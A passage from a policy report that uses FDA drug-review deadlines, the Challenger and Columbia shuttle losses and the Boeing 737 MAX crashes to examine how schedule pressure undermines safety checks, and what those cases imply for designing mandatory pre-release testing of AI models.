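In 2012, Carpenter and three new co-authors revisited the question with more data, first examining when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and nearly twelve times as likely as in month eight. There was no such surge before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the surge moved from month 12 to month 10 when the target did.

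They then looked at the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those approved near the deadline had more safety alerts, 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal figure is again very uncertain. The paper's standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to 32, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

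An independent team got a smaller but more precise estimate. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.1.

FDA staff, including Nardinelli, found no such link. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new black-box warnings. Neither outcome was associated with review time or clinical trial size. The team concluded that reviewers probably could not have predicted these problems from the data they had.

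The disagreement may come partly from what each team counted. Downing and colleagues covered biological medicines and included official safety communications, which made up 59 of their 123 safety events. With more events, they had a better chance of detecting a modest effect. The FDA team counted only the most serious outcomes, so it had fewer cases, and its result is weak evidence that deadlines do no harm.

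### Rushed reviewers or difficult drugs

Even a solid link between approvals just before the deadline and later safety problems would not prove that deadlines make reviewers careless. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and spend the full ten months on the difficult ones, which would have had more safety problems anyway. If so, problems should become more common as reviews get longer, whether or not there is a deadline, and drugs approved after the deadline should have the most. If rushing is to blame, problems should cluster just before the deadline, and the cluster should move when the deadline does.

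Downing and colleagues found some evidence that the difficulty of a drug's review is related to later problems. Drugs that the FDA approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems, as one would expect if those were the easy cases. But approval near the deadline was still associated with more problems in the same analysis, which accounted for short reviews.

Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time in review before 1992, when there was no deadline. The near-deadline drugs still did worse. This suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, although the FDA and its methods of detecting side effects had changed a lot between the two periods.

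They suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks, when reviewers settle the warnings and dosage advice on the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained about a rush to finalize labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. This would fit a pattern in which the FDA approves the right drugs but gives doctors worse instructions for using them.

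The best evidence of rushing comes from increases in approvals around dates that are not official deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. Approvals also rise at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. These dates don't affect how hard a drug is to assess, so they help to separate the effects of rushing from those of difficulty.

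Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects in both the US and the EU, though the American estimate was only marginally significant once the team compared drugs for the same disease in the same year. December drugs were no more novel than others and had not been under review for longer. Companies did not seem to be timing their applications strategically, because American drugs due for a decision in December were no riskier. December drugs also had more reported problems in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until that month.

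Together, the studies suggest that rushing is part of the explanation, and difficulty probably accounts for some of the rest. The studies cover only approved drugs, so they would miss any good drugs that hurried reviewers turned down. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that abolishing a formal deadline would not end rushing, because reviewers find other dates to work towards. AI testers could do the same with the developer's planned launch date, which they would still know.

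### What slow approval cost

In the late 1980s, before the 1992 law, the median review took 29 months, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby group. More than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first, and almost 60% were available there for over a year before Americans could get them. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, getting it to patients 14 months sooner prevents nearly 1,200 more.

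Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December approvals cost at least 1,400 lives a year in the US and the EU. They reach this figure by treating 7.6% of the extra reports as deaths, though a report doesn't prove that the drug was the cause. They accept that faster review could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious. In that case, they argue, relaxing the standard for every drug would make more sense than relaxing it only for those that come up for review just before a holiday.

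Deadlines and additional staff both made the FDA faster. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and fees helped pay for the growth. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is compatible with Carpenter's results, because extra reviewers may have improved most reviews while the deadline worsened the last-minute ones. An agency given the deadline without the extra staff would probably have done worse overall.

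### Priority reviews, early approvals and vouchers

The FDA's faster tracks are harder to judge because they handle different drugs. In the FDA staff study, priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to get a new black-box warning. The FDA team attributed this to doctors accepting more risk when treating serious conditions, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. That explanation is reasonable, so the higher rate can't simply be blamed on the shorter deadline.

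Under accelerated approval, a company needs less evidence before it can start selling a drug. For example, the FDA may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours and ask the company to show later that patients live longer. In Downing and colleagues' study, drugs on this track had later safety problems at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs later had some safety action, mostly new warnings, and that two left the market for safety reasons. Because there is no comparison group of ordinary cancer drugs, these figures are weak evidence about the effect of faster approval.

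In June 2025 the FDA went much further with its national priority vouchers, which promise selected companies a decision in one to two months. Companies can qualify by, for example, making medicines in the United States or lowering their prices. The agency awarded the first nine vouchers that October and announced its first approval under the scheme, for an antibiotic, in December. In early 2026 it postponed decisions on at least two other drugs after reviewers raised concerns about safety or effectiveness. Reviewers could still get more time, which is encouraging, but the scheme is too new to have a safety record. In Downing and colleagues' study, drugs that had problems typically had their first one more than four years after approval.

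### What carries over to AI testing

Three features of the FDA's clocks are relevant to AI: what happens when time runs out, who pays, and whether the clock can stop.

If the regulator misses an approval deadline, the drug stays off the market, but reviewers still seem to rush. AI proposals that let a compulsory evaluation lapse at the deadline are closer to the 30-day clock, but they lack the clinical hold. If Congress chose that design, it could also copy the hold, including the rule that missing information is a sufficient reason to use it. A tester could then stop a release because the developer had never provided a working connection, without first finding a danger.

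Fees could also pay for AI testers. The drug industry's fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on new drug reviews in 2008. The administration expected them to average about $1.4 billion a year from 2023 to 2027, according to a letter on the government site GovInfo. On the earlier estimate, the staff for a 45-day review of AI models would cost roughly $1.2 million per release, a small expense for a large developer.

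The risk in charging companies for reviews is what they get in return. The FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry every five years, and the current law expires on 30 September 2027. The agency's latest proposal keeps the ten- and six-month targets and adds an outside assessment of its reviews, including missed deadlines, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes for 2028-2032*. A law on AI testing could charge developers a fee without giving them a say in how long testers get or the power to withhold the money if a review runs late.

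The FDA also has ways to protect its reviewers from a company's delays. It can refuse to start reviewing an incomplete application, and it can extend the target date by three months if it discovers a factory that the company left off its list. It also plans to hold advisory committee meetings at least two months before the target date for ordinary drugs, so that reviewers have time to use the advice. An AI law could copy the rule on incomplete applications by starting the testing period only once testers have a working model and the documents they need.

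Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators would hold drugs they approved during a rush and review them again before companies could sell them. AI testers could do something similar with models they cleared on the last day. Developers would more readily accept a short recheck after release, but that would be no use for models whose weights they had already published.

Other differences also weaken the comparison. Drug reviewers spend their ten months assessing evidence from human trials that typically took five to ten years. AI testers have to produce much of their evidence within the testing period, so they lose more from a short deadline. A developer may also still be training its model during testing, whereas a drug's chemical formula stays the same during review.

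The FDA can keep a product off the market, so the danger of its deadlines is that a rushed reviewer may approve a drug too easily. Most AI testers can't block a release, and if they are rushed they may have nothing to report when the developer releases the model. No one has measured how much harm that does. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI kept up their pace of nine models in three months, it would take more than nine years to collect as many cases as the 337 drugs in Carpenter's second study.

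## Schedule pressure in aviation and spaceflight

The FDA's reviewers hurry to meet target dates the agency negotiated with industry. In spaceflight and aviation, organizations more often set their own deadlines. Official investigators found that schedule pressure was one cause of the loss of two space shuttles and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. The reforms that followed mostly protect time by specifying who may delay a launch or delivery, rather than by setting a fixed number of days.

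### Challenger and the night before launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed.

NASA had promised to make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required many flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the programme. NASA had scheduled 15 for 1986, probably more than it could have managed, and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. Of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed, technicians had taken 45 from other shuttles.

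The flights also came too close together for engineers to learn from each one. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found O-ring damage.

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leak of soot past a seal. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, replied that he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

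Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

The evidence was ambiguous because soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Contractors normally had to prove that they were ready to launch, but Lund told the Presidential Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". AI evaluators would face a similar burden of proof under the imminent-danger standard in Anthropic's draft bill.

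Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep NASA from flying until April. Similarly, a developer might resist giving testers three more days because the testers could then ask for the same with every later model.

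The commission established that the launch rate had overstretched NASA, but it did not establish that the launch rate had caused the decision to launch that morning. Officials testified under oath that nobody outside NASA had pressed them to launch, and the commission accepted this. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer", NASA.

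The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident attributed much of it to causes other than schedule pressure. It found that the booster joint had a bad design and that managers had come to treat the joint's faults as an acceptable risk. Mulloy had waived a launch restriction for six flights in a row without his superiors knowing. The officials in charge of the launch never heard about Thiokol's objections, and the Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call on which Thiokol raised them.

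### Columbia and 19 February 2004

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. A piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch on 16 January 2003 and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced the schedule pressure to the planned launch of Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. NASA had to deliver it by 19 February 2004, more than a year after the accident. The station was late and over budget, and NASA wanted to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The date had looked realistic in 2001, but by late 2002, delays meant that NASA would have to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it.

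Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February, the target date for launching Node 2. Programme managers reported each month on how many spare days remained, and they recovered lost days by cutting tests, planning work over holidays and adding a third shift. In a December 2002 slide, they estimated that the launch would most probably happen between 19 March and 19 April but still listed 19 February as the target.

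The clearest effect of schedule pressure on safety work came after a flight in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Specialists recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers had done this for every earlier foam loss they had noticed from that part of the tank. This time they only assigned someone to find the cause, so shuttles could keep flying while the investigation went on. The deadline was 5 December, almost four weeks after the next planned launch, and managers later moved it until after Columbia's flight as well.

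During Columbia's last flight, managers worried mostly about how the foam strike would affect the next launch. Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, reviewed the argument NASA had used to keep flying after a foam loss in October and called it "lousy". Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from orbit, but managers declined to request them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this to Challenger because engineers again had to prove there was a danger, this time without the images that might have shown it.

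Senior managers denied that there had been undue pressure, but many employees said there had. The board agreed with the employees, concluding that the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions in the months before the launch. It was more cautious about the two foam strikes, writing that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled them.

The caution was sensible, because foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, 20 years before NASA chose the Node 2 date. Each safe landing had made it easier for managers to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The board also blamed budget cuts, poor communication and a safety office that depended on the shuttle programme for money. Engineers had estimated the damage with a mathematical model tested only on debris about 1/400 the size of the piece that hit Columbia.

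### The 737 MAX and its rival

Boeing's commercial rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, in December 2010. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967, because it could deliver an update sooner than a new design. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each triggered the software repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

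The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes heavy pressure to keep the programme's costs down and finish on time. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Rick Larsen, a Democratic congressman whose district includes Boeing factories, said the clocks were a message to staff that production dates came before safety.

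Much of the competitive pressure was about cost and training rather than time. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. A longer certification period would not have removed this incentive, just as a minimum testing period for AI does not stop a developer from withholding information from testers.

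The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls such arrangements nearly universal among manufacturers, because the FAA lacks the staff to do all the checking itself. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Anyone who wants an AI regulator modelled on the FAA would have to decide how much testing to leave to developers' employees.

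According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee named production pressure as one of five main factors in the crashes. The others were faulty assumptions about design and performance, concealment, the delegates' conflict of interest, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The one-sentence summary in the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to engineering assumptions, secrecy and weak oversight, and does not mention the schedule. The committee made a good case that Boeing was in a hurry, but a weaker one that more time would have prevented the crashes, since a Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012, about five years before the MAX entered service.

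### Technical authority outside the programme

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch.

In October 2002, such an authority could have protected time for the investigation by classifying the foam loss as an anomaly, without setting a testing period. The next shuttle would then have had to wait for an explanation, and managers could not have moved the investigation's deadline past the launch. In AI development, a comparable official could decide which test results must be resolved before release. The official's pay and promotion would have to be independent of the release date.

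NASA tried to strengthen its safety office after Challenger, but by 2003 the office mainly gave advice and set policy, and safety staff depended on the programmes they checked. The reform NASA began in 2005 has lasted longer. It first set up an independent technical authority, then soon replaced it with separate engineering, safety and health authorities, which still exist. Employees can also file a formal dissent, which goes to increasingly senior officials until one of them settles it.

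In July 2025 hundreds of current and former NASA employees used the language of formal dissent in a public letter, the Voyager Declaration. They objected to any change in technical authority made for reasons other than safety, and warned of a growing culture of silence. NASA was then losing about a fifth of its staff. The technical authorities formally remained in place, but the people who relied on them doubted that they would stay strong.

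A NASA investigation published in February 2026 gave further reason for doubt. It examined the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which carried two astronauts to the space station and suffered thruster failures. NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. After long internal disagreement about the risk, NASA nonetheless brought the capsule home empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned in another company's spacecraft the following March. The dissenting engineers had time to make their case partly because the crew could wait safely on the station.

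### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law bars FAA employees from receiving bonuses for meeting aircraft certification deadlines, so an engineer who needs another month does not lose a bonus by asking for it. An AI testing law could include the same rule at almost no cost.

The act also requires the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf, and lets them contact the agency directly. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties. The act protects other employees of aircraft manufacturers from retaliation for reporting safety problems. The FAA must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about new safety-critical features before it delegates the job of checking them.

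An expert panel required by the act reported on Boeing in February 2024. It had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and held over 250 interviews, according to The Air Current. The panel found that Boeing had reorganized its delegates, which made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. Its members presented the findings at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that April.

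In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One involved the kind of interference that the law was meant to prevent. The FAA said a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX that the delegate had found did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The law gave the FAA grounds to act, but the total proposed fine was well under a tenth of the price of one aircraft.

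The act also required aircraft certified after 27 December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, which two new versions of the MAX lacked. Boeing could not get them certified by that deadline and warned that it might cancel one. Congress lifted the deadline that December in return for other safety improvements. This was a concession to Boeing, but it also meant the FAA did not have to rush. At the start of 2026 the FAA had still not certified either version, so it has been able to take its time even with a large manufacturer waiting.

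### The cap on 737 production

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts that held the panel in place and had not put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, along with weak FAA enforcement. The board did not mention the production schedule in its finding on the probable cause.

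From late January, the FAA refused to let Boeing build more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until the agency was satisfied with the quality of the work. A production cap protects time for checks in a different way than a minimum inspection period does. A factory that may not speed up has less reason to skip a check, and its managers cannot make up for a bad month by rushing the next one. The cap also had no expiry date, so Boeing could not wait for it to lapse.

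For more than a year the cap had little direct effect, because factory problems and a strike kept production below it. Boeing did not reach the cap of 38 a month until May 2025. In October, about 21 months after the limit began, the FAA reviewed Boeing's production lines and raised it to 42. Boeing planned to reach 47 a month during 2026. In September 2025 the FAA also began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, but only in alternate weeks. The FAA has loosened the cap in steps, deciding when Boeing was ready for each one.

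A similar limit on AI releases would delay new models. If a developer could release only one major model every six months, it would gain nothing by finishing its tests in the second month. But it could still test for a week and spend the rest on research, so the limit would need a testing requirement as well. Officials would also have to define a major model, which is harder than counting aircraft.

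### Deadlines without a rival

NASA did not face the kind of competition that Boeing did. In the 1980s it competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, but no company offered another shuttle. Columbia is the clearer example of schedule pressure without commercial competition, because the shuttle had stopped carrying ordinary commercial satellites after Challenger. The pressure to launch Node 2 on time came from NASA's need to keep political support, and NASA created much of that pressure by treating a planning date as a promise.

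AI developers also have reasons to hurry that would remain if every rival slowed down. They announce products, sign contracts with customers and make forecasts to investors. Staff who have worked for months towards a launch may not want to be the ones who delay it. A government that has paid for a system can press for delivery.

In the earlier example of two developers, keeping a mutual promise is worth 10 (in tens of millions of dollars) and breaking it is worth 7. Suppose training finishes late and a full test would make one developer miss an announced launch date, at a cost of 4. Keeping the promise is then worth only 6, so the developer breaks it, although its rival has done nothing wrong. A legal minimum with an expected fine of 4 would be even easier to break, because a missed date costing just over 1 would be enough.

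A pledge among rivals, or a law that merely equalizes their testing times, would therefore remove only part of the schedule pressure. A developer could reduce the rest by not announcing a launch date until testing is finished. It could also give the power to delay a release to someone who is not responsible for meeting the date, such as the independent board committee that each signatory of the White House accord promised to have. A company can take both steps without an antitrust waiver or its rivals' consent, but under heavy commercial pressure it could also reverse them on its own.
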